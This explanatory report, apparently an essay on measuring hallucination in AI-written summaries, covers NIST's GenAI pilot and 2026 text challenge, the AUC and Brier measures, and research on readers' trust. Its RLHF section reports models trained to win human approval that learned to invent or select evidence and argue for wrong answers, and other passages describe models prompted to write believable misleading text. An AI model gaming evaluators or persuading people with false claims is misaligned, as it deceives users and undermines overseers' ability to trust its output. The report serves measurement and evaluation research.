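# Measuring Hallucination and Factual Error in Generated Summaries

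## Background: from "human or AI?" to "factual or not?"

A language model is a computer program that writes by predicting, one small piece at a time, how a text is likely to continue. Developers train it on enormous collections of human writing, then train it further to follow instructions. Summarizing is among its most common uses. The user supplies source documents, and the model returns a short text that should convey their important points. Older summarization programs mostly copied whole sentences from the documents, whereas a language model writes its own. These sentences read far better, but they may contain a date, name or cause that appears in none of the documents.

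Researchers use the term "hallucination" for content in a summary that the source documents do not support. It is hard to notice because an invented sentence is usually as fluent as the supported ones around it, and a reader who wants a summary of 25 articles is unlikely to check it against all 25. Measuring how often it happens requires a test with fixed documents and a definition of error that different checkers apply in the same way. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun a series of public tests of generative AI that may come to include such a test.

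*Generative Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program (GenAI)* (NIST, 2025) describes the GenAI series as an umbrella for evaluations and measurement research. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory administers the series. The design is adversarial: some teams enter generators, which write texts, and others enter discriminators, which score how likely a text is to be machine-written. NIST passes the generators' texts to the discriminators and publishes the results for both.

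Lee and Iyer (2025) describe the program in stages in *NIST GenAI (pilot) Text-to-Text Evaluation Results*, a set of slides for a NIST workshop that March. The pilot's question was "Human or AI?", which concerns indistinguishability, or how far discriminators or people fail to tell generated text from human text. The next stage keeps that question and adds "Believable or Not?". The slides list "Factual or Not?" under "subsequent stages", whose content depends on feedback from participants and stakeholders. They include factual content only as an example of what might follow and give no date, task or metric for it.

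### The 2024 pilot

NIST opened the pilot in April 2024 and accepted the last submissions in January 2025. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes the task and the results. For each topic, generator teams received a topic statement describing what a reader wanted to know and about 25 relevant newswire articles. Their systems had to use these to produce a plain-text summary of at most 250 words without human help. Teams were to imagine the reader as a supervisory information analyst with a decision to make. They worked on ten topics in the first generator round and on all 45 in the second.

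Discriminator teams received a mix of human-written and machine-written summaries and gave each one a detection score between 0 and 1. A higher score meant the text was more likely to have come from a language model. For every topic in a test set, NIST included four summaries, each written by a different person.

The discriminators did not receive the source articles. This is reasonable for a contest about authorship, since readers who wonder whether a machine wrote something seldom have the source documents either. It also means the discriminators could not check a summary against the articles.

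The pilot used old articles, probably from the 2007 round of the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of summarization tests that NIST started in 2001. Iyer and colleagues say only that the articles came from the DUC website and do not give a year. NIST's *DUC 2007 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures* describes 45 topics with 25 documents each, a limit of 250 words and four human summaries per topic, and the pilot repeats its task description almost word for word. NIST (2024) also kept the 2007 rule about truncating overlong summaries in its instructions to generator teams, until it removed the sentence that September. The 2005 and 2006 tests fit less well. The 2006 test had 50 topics, according to *CL Research Summarization in DUC 2006*, a paper from one of its participants, and NIST's *DUC 2005 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures* gives 25 to 50 documents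 per topic.

If 2007 is the right year, the articles came from the Associated Press and the New York Times between 1998 and 2000, and from the Chinese agency Xinhua between 1996 and 2000. Their age is useful for a test of authorship, because people wrote the human summaries more than a decade before chatbots could have helped them. The articles would be less suited to a test of facts, because they describe the world of a quarter of a century ago, and a summary can follow them exactly but be wrong about the present.

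In 2007, too, human assessors graded readability and content but not accuracy as such. They gave scores from 1 to 5 for five aspects of readability, including grammar and coherence, and for the amount of information that helped to answer the topic's questions (Dang, 2007, in *Document Understanding Conference DUC 2007*). One topic asked which countries had signed the Ottawa Treaty against land mines, how many had ratified it, and which had refused and why. In one program's summary, which scored 4 out of 5 for content, Jordan joins 127 countries that had already endorsed the treaty, and in the next sentence South Africa is about to join "more than 100 countries" in signing it "this week". Each sentence was presumably correct when it appeared in a newspaper, but together and without dates they are confusing, and none of the assessors' scales was designed to measure this kind of confusion.

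### AUC and the Brier score

NIST scored the pilot with two measures, one based on the order in which a discriminator ranks the texts and the other on how close its scores come to the right answer.

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots, for every possible cut-off, the share of AI texts that a discriminator correctly flags against the share of human texts that it wrongly flags. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen AI text has a higher detection score than a randomly chosen human text, with a tie counting as half. Suppose a discriminator gives three AI summaries 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and two human summaries 0.2 and 0.6. The AI summary scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.5 and 0.6, so AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value near 0 means that the human text scores higher in almost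 every pair.

The Brier score is an average squared error. For an AI text the right answer is 1, so a detection score of p costs (1 − p)². For a human text the right answer is 0, and the cost is p². NIST reports the two averages separately, as BrierT for the AI texts (the "targets") and BrierN for the human ones (the "nontargets"). With the same five summaries:

- BrierT = (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.1²) / 3 = 0.35 / 3, or about 0.12
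- BrierN = (0.2² + 0.6²) / 2 = 0.40 / 2 = 0.20

The overall Brier score is an average of the two halves, which should be weighted by the proportion of AI texts in the population of interest. That proportion is usually unknown, so NIST follows the custom of weighting the halves equally, which gives about 0.16 here. A perfect score is 0. A discriminator that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25, and one that always assigns full probability to the wrong answer scores 1.

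Both measures are necessary because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a discriminator gives the AI texts 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 and the human texts 0.01 and 0.02. Its AUC is a perfect 1, but anyone who read the scores as probabilities would conclude that people wrote all five texts. The high BrierT, about 0.92, reflects this error. NIST's 2024 instructions to generator teams define success with the same two measures. A good generator pushes the discriminators' AUC toward 0.5 and their Brier score toward 0.25, the values associated with guessing.

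### What the pilot found

The pilot drew 172 registrations, but only six teams entered generators and eleven entered discriminators. In the first discriminator round, NIST generated all the machine-written summaries itself, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Discriminator performance varied widely, even within one academic team. The team's best entry reached an AUC of 0.996 against GPT-3.5 and 1.000 against GPT-4, while another gave nearly every text a score of zero, which produced the worst possible BrierT and an AUC of 0.48. Iyer and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how well the two models escaped detection.

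Later rounds added the outside teams' summaries. The final test set held 1,503 AI summaries and 180 human ones. Of the AI summaries, 1,215 came from outside teams and 288 from NIST's two models. GPT-3.5 was used for only 27 of the 45 topics because the articles for the others exceeded its input limit.

Lee and Iyer summarized the many pairings by counting wins. A discriminator submission beat a generator submission if its AUC was above 0.5 and its BrierT was below 0.25.

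| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summaries | 64 | 430 | 1,503 |
| Human summaries | 40 | 100 | 180 |
| Outside discriminator teams | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Discriminator submissions | 50 | 137 | 161 |
| Discriminators' win rate | 52% | 56% | 76% |

Iyer and colleagues also saw AUC values rise, and they take the trend as a sign that discriminators generally improved. They are probably right, but the size of the jump is hard to interpret. The test set changed each round, and each new one included the previous round's summaries, on which teams had already seen their results. Almost half of the outside discriminator teams had dropped out by the end. The rate is also calculated over submissions, and one company filed 92 of the 161 in the last round. Lee and Iyer present the figures as descriptive statistics, without estimates of uncertainty, and mention a submission that gave every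 text a score of 1. They wanted such entries removed before anyone drew inferences.

The rule for a win is also lenient because it leaves out BrierN. A discriminator that gave every human summary 0.90 and every AI summary 0.91 would have an AUC of 1 and a BrierT below 0.01, so it would win every contest even though it would misclassify every human summary as AI-written.

In the third round, results varied widely between pairings of discriminators and generators. One company's only entry, a discriminator, reached an AUC of at least 0.996 against 26 generator submissions, including GPT-4's, with both halves of its Brier score close to zero. One academic team's generator submission reduced another discriminator's AUC to 0.008, meaning that the human text got the higher detection score in more than 99% of pairs. Iyer and colleagues caution that some discriminators may have succeeded by responding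 to the linguistic habits of the particular people who wrote the human summaries. If these are the 2007 summaries, ten people wrote them.

The models in the pilot are now several generations old, and detection has improved too. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial AI-text detectors and one open-source model on a large body of text that varied in topic, length and the AI model used. The best detector, Pangram, had error rates close to zero, both for labeling human text as AI and for labeling AI text as human. It remained largely accurate on passages of fewer than 50 words and on AI text that other tools had rewritten to look human. It was also the only one of the four that could keep its false positive rate at or below 0.5 percent and still detect AI text. The question "human or AI?" may therefore be quite answerable, at least for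 text written entirely by a machine.

Knowing whether a human or an AI wrote a text does not settle whether the text is factually correct. An accurate summary of the land mine articles becomes false if one clause is changed to say that the United States signed the treaty instead of refusing. The wording is nearly identical, so a discriminator that never sees the articles has no basis for scoring the two versions differently. Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot "does not address the differentiation between 'factual' and 'non-factual' semantic content", which they call a potential topic for future challenges. They also list automatic measures of summary quality, but base their analysis only on AUC and the Brier scores. The 2024 instructions had contrasted "factual" with "fake". "Non-factual" suits summaries better, since "fake" suggests an intention to deceive and most errors in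 summaries are not meant to deceive.

### The 2026 Text Challenge

The second stage is the 2026 GenAI Text Challenge. NIST (2025) published a first evaluation plan in September 2025, and NIST (2026) revised it in February 2026. The challenge keeps generators and discriminators and adds a third kind of participant, prompters, who write the instructions that make a generator produce its text.

In the pilot, teams ran their own systems and submitted the output. Now each generator team submits its system in a sealed software package, which NIST runs on its own servers, by default without internet access. The test data stay hidden from participants. Every generator team must also register as a prompter.

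For each topic, a prompter writes two kinds of prompt. The first is meant to make the generator produce an accurate, relevant and well-organized text. The second is meant to make it produce a fluent text that is inaccurate or misleading but that the general public would believe. NIST says it collects the second kind so that developers can use the results to train detectors to recognize such texts.

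Each prompt has a "truthfulness" field, which is 0 if the prompter intends the text to be factual and 1 if the prompter intends it to mislead, the reverse of what the name suggests. This field is the closest thing in the challenge to a factual label, but it records the prompter's intention, not the accuracy of the text. A generator asked for factual text can still get a date wrong, and one asked to mislead may refuse or write something that happens to be true. Someone would have to check the texts to turn the field into a measure of factuality, and the plan does not provide for that. The development data that NIST promises participants include correct answers for whether a text is AI-generated and how far human readers believed it.

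Discriminators in the challenge return the detection score from the pilot and a believability score for each text. The believability score is the predicted share of the general public who would believe the text's main message, from 0 for nobody to 1 for everybody. NIST divides this scale into five bands that correspond to readers' judgments. A score up to 0.2 means "I strongly disbelieve it", 0.2 to 0.4 means leaning toward disbelief, 0.4 to 0.6 means unsure, 0.6 to 0.8 means leaning toward belief, and above 0.8 means "I strongly believe it". NIST intends to compare the predictions with human readers' judgments.

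A discriminator gets no reference text for this task. Its developers may let it rely on what its model learned in training, or add a fact-checking component if they think it will help. Either way, the discriminator has to predict how an unassisted reader reacts at the moment of reading, and NIST states that the score does not reflect whether anyone could verify the information. A successful generator has an AUC near 0.5, a Brier score near 0.25 and believability close to 1, although NIST's several criteria for believability are hard to reconcile.

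The revision also changed what prompters work from. In the first plan, they worked from "a given topic/source document". In the second, they work from a topic statement, though the challenge's web page keeps the older wording. A text written from a topic statement alone is not a summary. A checker could still assess whether it is true of the world, but would have no source documents to compare it with. A factual stage for summaries would have to bring back the source documents used in the pilot and also give them to the checkers, which the pilot did not do.

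The timetable has slipped by at least half a year. The dates in the last column below come from NIST's *GenAI* page for the text challenge, which NIST updated after the second plan.

| | Plan of September 2025 | Plan of February 2026 | Challenge page, later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration closes | December 31, 2025 | March 31, 2026 | April 30, 2026 |
| Round-table with registrants | January 21, 2026 | April 27, 2026 | July 2026 |
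| Dry run | January 28 to March 25, 2026 | May 25 to June 30, 2026 | September to October 2026 |
| Scored evaluation | April 22 to June 17, 2026 | Two phases, July 27 to August 31 and September 28 to October 30, 2026 | Two phases, no dates |

The dry run seems to have missed its September start. In late October 2026, NIST's home page for the program listed the text challenge as ongoing, with an October launch, but described dry-run submissions as available "soon". The two publications listed there were both about the pilot. As of December 2026, then, the believability stage has no public results, and the factual stage is still listed under "subsequent stages", as it was in March 2025.

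## Why human-like and believable text can still be wrong

In NIST's 2026 challenge, a generator succeeds if discriminators cannot tell its texts from human ones and readers would believe them. A false text can meet both standards. A short calculation shows that indistinguishability depends little on accuracy. The evidence on believability comes mainly from experiments that compared how accurate people thought a text was with its actual accuracy.

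### How errors affect AUC

Suppose a share *a* of AI summaries and a share *h* of human summaries contain at least one error. Suppose also that a discriminator spots every error and uses no other information. It gives a summary a detection score of 1 if the summary contains an error and 0 otherwise.

In a random pair of one AI and one human summary, the AI summary scores higher only if it contains an error and the human one does not, which has probability *a*(1 − *h*). The two tie if both contain errors or neither does, which has probability *ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*). Since a tie counts as half,

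AUC = *a*(1 − *h*) + ½[*ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)] = ½ + (*a* − *h*)/2

Suppose 10% of AI summaries and 2% of human summaries contain errors. The AI makes errors five times as often as people do, but a discriminator that detects every error and relies on nothing else would have an AUC of only 0.54 at telling who wrote what, against 0.5 for guessing. Its best Brier score would be about 0.243, against 0.25 for guessing, achieved by giving a 0.83 probability of AI authorship to a summary with an error and 0.48 to one without. A generator with an error in every tenth summary could therefore come very close to NIST's definition of success on both measures.

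A gap this small is also hard to detect with the numbers of texts in the pilot. In the last round, each new generator submission consisted of 45 summaries, one per topic, and Iyer and colleagues compared them with 180 human ones. If all these summaries were independent, the standard error of the discriminator's AUC would be

½√[*a*(1 − *a*)/45 + *h*(1 − *h*)/180] ≈ 0.023

The AUC of 0.54 is less than two standard errors above 0.5, with a 95% interval from about 0.495 to 0.585. Chance could also hide the difference, since about one sample in six would have errors in at most two of the 45 AI summaries, and the AUC would then typically be 0.51 or lower. With three times as many summaries of both kinds, the gap would be about three standard errors. These estimates treat the summaries as independent, which is a simplification because they share topics and a small group of people wrote the human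 ones.

The 10% is an illustration, and the true figure depends heavily on what counts as an error. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examines 41,331 summaries that three AI browsers wrote of news articles. A language model split the summaries into sentences and compared each with the article. On average, the article fully supported 82.8% of the sentences. It contradicted the others or did not contain enough information to verify them. Since most summaries have several sentences, the share of summaries with at least one unsupported sentence may be well above 10%. But a checker this strict would also flag more human summaries, and AUC depends only on the difference between the shares of AI and human summaries flagged. If 60% of AI summaries and 50% of human ones contained an unsupported sentence, AUC would be 0.55.

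Detectors that do much better than this must be using something besides errors. Errors alone could have produced the near-perfect AUC values of the pilot's strongest detector only if nearly every AI summary contained an error and almost no human summary did. The detector much more likely relied on wording and structure, which need not be related to accuracy. For example, a generator that opened every summary with the same stock phrase would be easy to detect even if all its statements were correct.

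People who try to guess authorship also rely on style. In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), 275 Australians compared a clinician's summary of a medical consultation with an AI's and guessed which one the AI had written. They based their guesses on tone, uniform structure and emotional flatness, and rarely on clinical errors. Such cues can mislead. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), participants judged whether research abstracts were human-written, AI-generated or human-written with AI edits, and did no better than chance on any of the three. One participant attributed some needlessly complicated phrases to an AI, but a person had written them.

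### Why most errors are invisible without the source documents

No real discriminator spots every error. If a discriminator flags a share *d* of the summaries that contain errors and a share *f* of those that do not, its AUC is ½ + (*d* − *f*)(*a* − *h*)/2. With the same error rates as before, a discriminator that flagged half of the summaries with errors and none of the others would have an AUC of 0.52.

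In the pilot, *d* was probably far below one half, because the discriminators did not receive the source articles. Without the source, a discriminator may still detect a contradiction within the summary or an impossible date, and one built on a language model may detect a falsehood about a famous event because the facts were in its training data. But a wrong number, a swapped name or a misattributed quotation usually looks just like a correct one.

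In an extreme case, a summary can be fully human-like even though the source documents support almost nothing in it. This would happen if a generator answered every request with a new human-written summary of some other topic. A discriminator that received neither the topic nor the documents could only guess, because the text would be human writing, and its AUC would be 0.5. Anyone who had the documents would notice the problem at once.

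### What perfect indistinguishability would imply

We can learn something about errors from indistinguishability if the discriminator also receives the source documents. If no possible discriminator could then tell AI summaries from human ones, the two kinds would have to contain errors equally often. Otherwise, a discriminator could use the difference in error rates to do better than chance.

Mathematicians express this with the total variation distance between two probability distributions. Let *P* be the distribution of AI summaries together with their source documents, and *Q* the distribution of human summaries together with theirs, for the same mix of topics. For any yes-or-no question about a summary and its documents, one can compare the share of "yes" answers under *P* and under *Q*. The total variation distance, TV(*P*, *Q*), is the largest difference that any such question can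 produce. "Does the summary contain a statement that the documents do not support?" is one of these questions, so

|*a* − *h*| ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*)

If the distance is zero, *a* equals *h*, and if it is small, the two error rates must be close. On an equal mix of AI and human summaries, the best possible discriminator identifies the author with probability ½ + TV/2, where TV is the distance. If it were right only 54% of the time, the error rates could differ by at most 8 percentage points. The AUC formula gives a similar limit. If no discriminator can exceed an AUC of *A*, the gap between the error rates is at most 2*A* − 1, because a larger gap would let the error-spotting discriminator exceed *A*.

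This argument has limited practical use because it requires the best possible discriminator, and a contest includes only those that teams entered. If all of them fail, the texts may be indistinguishable, or the discriminators may be weak. The argument also applies only to questions that the discriminator has enough information to answer. Source documents are enough to judge faithfulness, but judging factuality also requires the relevant facts about the world.

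A generator that matches people exactly will also reproduce the mistakes they make when they summarize. Besides careless errors, language models can pick up popular misconceptions from the human writing they learn from. The benchmark *TruthfulQA* (2021) tests for "imitative falsehoods", which models produce by imitating false statements that people make. *TruthfulQA* suggested that making models larger was unlikely to solve the problem by itself, and the large models of 2021 were much less truthful than people on this test. That result is now old, but the goal of resembling human writing still does nothing by itself to discourage a generator from repeating misconceptions.

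### Conflicting aims for the believability score

Believability is worth measuring because a false text that many people believe can do more harm than one that nobody believes. However, NIST's February 2026 plan gives discriminators two conflicting aims. Their task is to predict readers' belief, but the plan also counts "lower believability scores assigned to inaccurate or misleading content" as a sign of success.

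Suppose 80% of readers would believe a false report that a common medicine had been recalled. A discriminator that returns 0.8 predicts the readers' reaction correctly but gives a misleading text a high score. Returning 0.2 would give the text a suitably low score but underestimate the share of readers who believe it by 60 percentage points. No score can both predict how many readers will believe a false text and mark it down for being false. The conflict is worst for false texts that nearly everyone believes, which are also the most dangerous.

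On the challenge's web page, NIST instead says that believability scores should correlate well with the proportion of people who express "high degrees of belief" in the main message. This removes the conflict, and NIST also says it will adjust and finalize the plan after discussions with registrants. Correlation alone would be a lenient standard, though. If 20%, 60% and 100% of readers believe three texts, a discriminator that predicts 10%, 30% and 50% has a perfect correlation, although each prediction is half the true value. An average squared error, as in the Brier score, would penalize those predictions.

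The scale is also ambiguous because it mixes the share of readers who believe a text with how strongly each of them believes it. If every reader leans toward believing a text but isn't sure, the correct score depends on how the scale is read. If leaning counts as belief, 100% of readers believe the text and the correct score is 1. In the plan's five bands, leaning toward belief means a score between 0.6 and 0.8. If only high degrees of belief count, as on the web page, the correct score is 0 or close to it.

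Believability also counts in favor of generators and prompters whether their text is accurate or deliberately misleading. If a team succeeded completely, its true and false texts would score equally high, and no one could use the scores to tell them apart. The plan's research objectives define believability as whether a system can present "incorrect or questionable information" in a way that the user trusts.

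NIST could avoid most of these problems by having discriminators estimate both the share of readers who would believe a text and the probability that the text is accurate. Someone would have to check the texts for accuracy to score the second estimate.

### When style improves and accuracy does not

In 2023, several groups built cheap imitations of ChatGPT by training smaller models on its answers, and some reported that these were nearly as good as the original. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim with models of up to 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. About 70 crowdworkers compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. They rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

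The same kind of training made the models worse at factual questions. On Natural Questions, a set of questions with short answers from Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20% before imitation training and 15% after it, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The training did improve the models' style. GPT-4, which the researchers used as a judge, found an authoritative tone in 57% of the original model's answers and 98% of answers from the model trained on the most imitation data. The imitation models also became much more likely to use a list where ChatGPT did.

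The crowdworkers did not rate the answers to Natural Questions, so the study does not show how many factual errors they overlooked. It does show that a model can approach a better one in human ratings while its factual accuracy falls. Replacing the crowdworkers with an AI judge would not have revealed the drop in accuracy, since GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, looked more directly at the errors people miss. They had models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They used hidden instructions to set the writing style, for example "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and uncertainly. Crowdworkers then marked errors in the texts and were told they could check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked 300 texts themselves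 to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out texts in which the model refused the request.

| Style | Factual errors, found by crowdworkers | Factual errors, found by researchers | Input misrepresented, found by crowdworkers | Input misrepresented, found by researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
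| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowdworkers found fewer errors than the researchers in every row, and the gap was largest for assertive texts. As the texts became more assertive, the crowdworkers reported fewer errors while the researchers found more. The last two columns are especially relevant to summaries because a summary is unfaithful when it misrepresents its input. The crowdworkers had the input in front of them when they judged these errors.

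The researchers' figures are less certain than they look. The 300 texts covered five styles, with about 60 texts each, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three texts. The researchers also knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. But these problems are much too small to explain why the crowdworkers missed most of the errors in assertive texts.

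Hosking and colleagues also showed crowdworkers some answers that belonged to a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no less factually accurate, and the crowdworkers had instructions to judge facts regardless of the prompt. They still marked more factual errors in these answers. A bad overall impression seems to have made them suspect errors of every kind, and a good impression may do the opposite.

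### How well readers tell right answers from wrong ones

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured readers' judgment with AUC, which NIST also uses for authorship. In their main experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with an AI's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Here AUC is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

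Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUC between 0.59 and 0.60 for all three models. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers did much better, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful that the models' explanations did not convey. The test was hard because the researchers had chosen questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so that only 50% to 63% of the answers were correct, and because most participants had no expert knowledge of the subjects.

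A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, while the shortest had about nine and stated only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Readers were more confident in answers with long explanations, but they were no better at telling which answers were right. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest ones.

Explanations can also hinder readers who are looking for errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check facts that an AI had extracted from three articles about endangered animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers had produced the wrong answers by asking a model for "plausible but incorrect answers", much as prompters in the NIST challenge ask for misleading texts. Some participants received the full article, others the three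 paragraphs that best matched the answer, and others an AI-written explanation of the answer.

Both kinds of help made people faster. Those with the three paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as those with the full article, but those with AI explanations accepted more answers and missed more of the errors. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, which biased the explanations somewhat, although the model sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. More neutral explanations might have misled people less. The participants remained highly confident, which suggests that they did not notice how many errors they were missing.

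### What happens when systems are rewarded for convincing people

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict these ratings, and train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. If people highly rate answers that merely look right, the model may learn to make wrong answers convincing.

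Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, with questions about long passages and with programming problems. For each question, a model chose one of two answers and argued for it, and 35 paid evaluators, who could consult the passage, had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run the code. After RLHF, people approved of the models' work more often, but it was hardly more often correct. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong answers before and after RLHF.

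| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from a model of evaluators' judgments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from a model of chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models had become better at inventing or selecting evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The evaluators had not become careless, since they spent about as much time as before, or slightly more.

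However, Wen and colleagues trained their models in an unusual way, which weakens their claim about RLHF in general. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model never received the passage. The model being trained received a version that was usually too short to answer the question. Under these conditions, a model can learn only to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, training with one of the two reward methods raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators.

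The critique casts doubt on whether normal training would produce such models, but it does not overturn the finding that people with the passage in front of them accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. For believability scores, the flawed version of the experiment may be the more relevant one, because a discriminator in the NIST challenge also judges how convincing a text is without any source document. A team that tuned its prompts to raise this score would be rewarding persuasive writing in much the same way.

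A study of political persuasion provides stronger evidence of a conflict between persuasion and accuracy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change the opinions of almost 77,000 British adults on 707 issues. They then used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. On a subset of claims, its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

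Models were most persuasive when instructed to focus on facts and evidence. This instruction changed opinions by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 points for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. It also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other instructions. The model also made over 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten. At these rates, a typical conversation would have contained about nine or ten inaccurate claims instead of two or fewer.

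False claims probably did not make the models more persuasive. When the researchers explicitly told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. Across all the experiments, the number of inaccurate claims made no difference to persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. The models persuaded people by giving them a lot of information, which was less accurate as a result. Another training method raised the share of accurate claims by almost five percentage points without a significant change in persuasion. Accuracy can therefore change without affecting how persuasive readers find a text.

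Hackenburg and colleagues studied models much closer to today's than those in the earlier experiments, and on a far larger scale. However, they measured changes in political opinion rather than belief in a summary, and a conversation gives a model more opportunities to persuade than a single text does. Their results also cast doubt on whether better models alone will solve the problem, because GPT-4.5, one of the largest models in the study, made inaccurate claims more often than the much older GPT-3.5.

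### What plausibility can tell a reader

Plausibility is still some evidence of accuracy, because readers know enough about the world to notice some impossible dates, contradictions and absurd numbers. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, readers were consistently better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, even on difficult questions outside their expertise. They improved when the researchers matched the wording of the explanations to the model's own confidence, so that a doubtful answer began with "I am not sure". Crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues also found some of the errors, particularly in cautious texts.

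*Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) also found a positive relationship, using a language model to grade 103 summaries for several qualities. Helpfulness correlated moderately with a score for factual accuracy (0.42) and with faithfulness (0.34). Because the same model graded helpfulness and other qualities, a favorable overall judgment of a summary may have raised several grades at once. The model rated longer summaries as more useful, although they were not more factually correct. Long explanations have a similar effect on human readers.

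Plausibility is a weak guide to whether a claim is true. Suppose a set of summaries contains 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, and readers believe 90% of the true claims and 70% of the false ones. Their AUC would be 0.60, about the same as that of the participants in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues.

| | True claims | False claims | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers believe | 810 | 70 | 8% |
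| Readers doubt | 90 | 30 | 25% |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 10% |

A claim that readers doubt is two and a half times as likely to be false as a claim picked at random, so it would be sensible to check doubted claims first. Readers' belief is much less informative, because it lowers the chance that a claim is false only from 10% to 8%. An evaluator who checked only the 120 doubted claims would miss 70 of the 100 false ones.

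## Deciding what counts as an error

Before anyone can check the claims in a summary, the designers of a factual stage must choose what to check them against. Source documents show whether a claim is faithful, and evidence about the world shows whether it is true. The two can disagree, as an invented example shows. Suppose a local newspaper publishes this report in early May:

> The council approved the new bridge on 4 May by 7 votes to 2. If the regional grant comes through, work will start in autumn.

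### Support and truth

A claim in a summary of this report may or may not be supported by the report, and it may be true or false, which gives four combinations.

| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| The report supports it | "The vote was 7 to 2", and the council's minutes agree | "The vote was 7 to 2", but the minutes record 6 to 3 |
| The report does not support it | "The bridge will replace one that closed in 2019", which public records confirm | "The vote was 8 to 1" |

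If a newspaper reports a vote as 7 to 2 but the minutes record it as 6 to 3, a summary that repeats the newspaper's count is faithful to the report but false. Whether to count this against the generator depends on the purpose of the test. A comparison of summarizing skill should probably not penalize a generator that worked from the report alone, but a reader who relies on the summary still gets the wrong vote count. Attributing the count avoids the problem, because "According to the newspaper, the vote was 7 to 2" is true whatever the minutes record. A summary can also be true but unfaithful, as it would be if the generator had learned the real result in training and wrote "6 to 3", contradicting the report.

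Researchers often assume these cases don't occur. *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) assumes that news articles are correct. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a document and outside knowledge never conflict. Neither assumption would be safe if NIST reused the pilot's old newswire articles.

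The choice of reference can change an error rate drastically. Suppose an evaluator checks these six sentences in mid-May, when the minutes confirm the reported vote, no public document gives a cost, and the grant is still undecided.

| Sentence in the summary | Compared with the report | Compared with the world |
|---|---|---|
| The council approved the bridge by 7 votes to 2. | Supported | True |
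| The council approved the bridge by 8 votes to 1. | Contradicted | False |
| The bridge will replace one that closed in 2019. | Not mentioned | True |
| The bridge will cost $12 million. | Not mentioned | Unknown |
| Work on the bridge has begun. | Contradicted | False |
| Work on the bridge will start in autumn. | Supported only if the grant comes through | Unknown |

The six sentences have three correct error rates, each based on a different definition of error. Five are errors when judged against the report, a rate of 83%. Two are false when judged against the world, a rate of 33%, or 67% if the evaluator also counts the two whose truth is unknown.

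A test of factuality also needs a date, because "Work on the bridge has begun" is false in May and may be true in October, although the report has not changed. And it needs a rule for claims that nobody can verify. The cost of $12 million may be correct by chance, and an evaluator who finds no evidence for it has not shown that it is false.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

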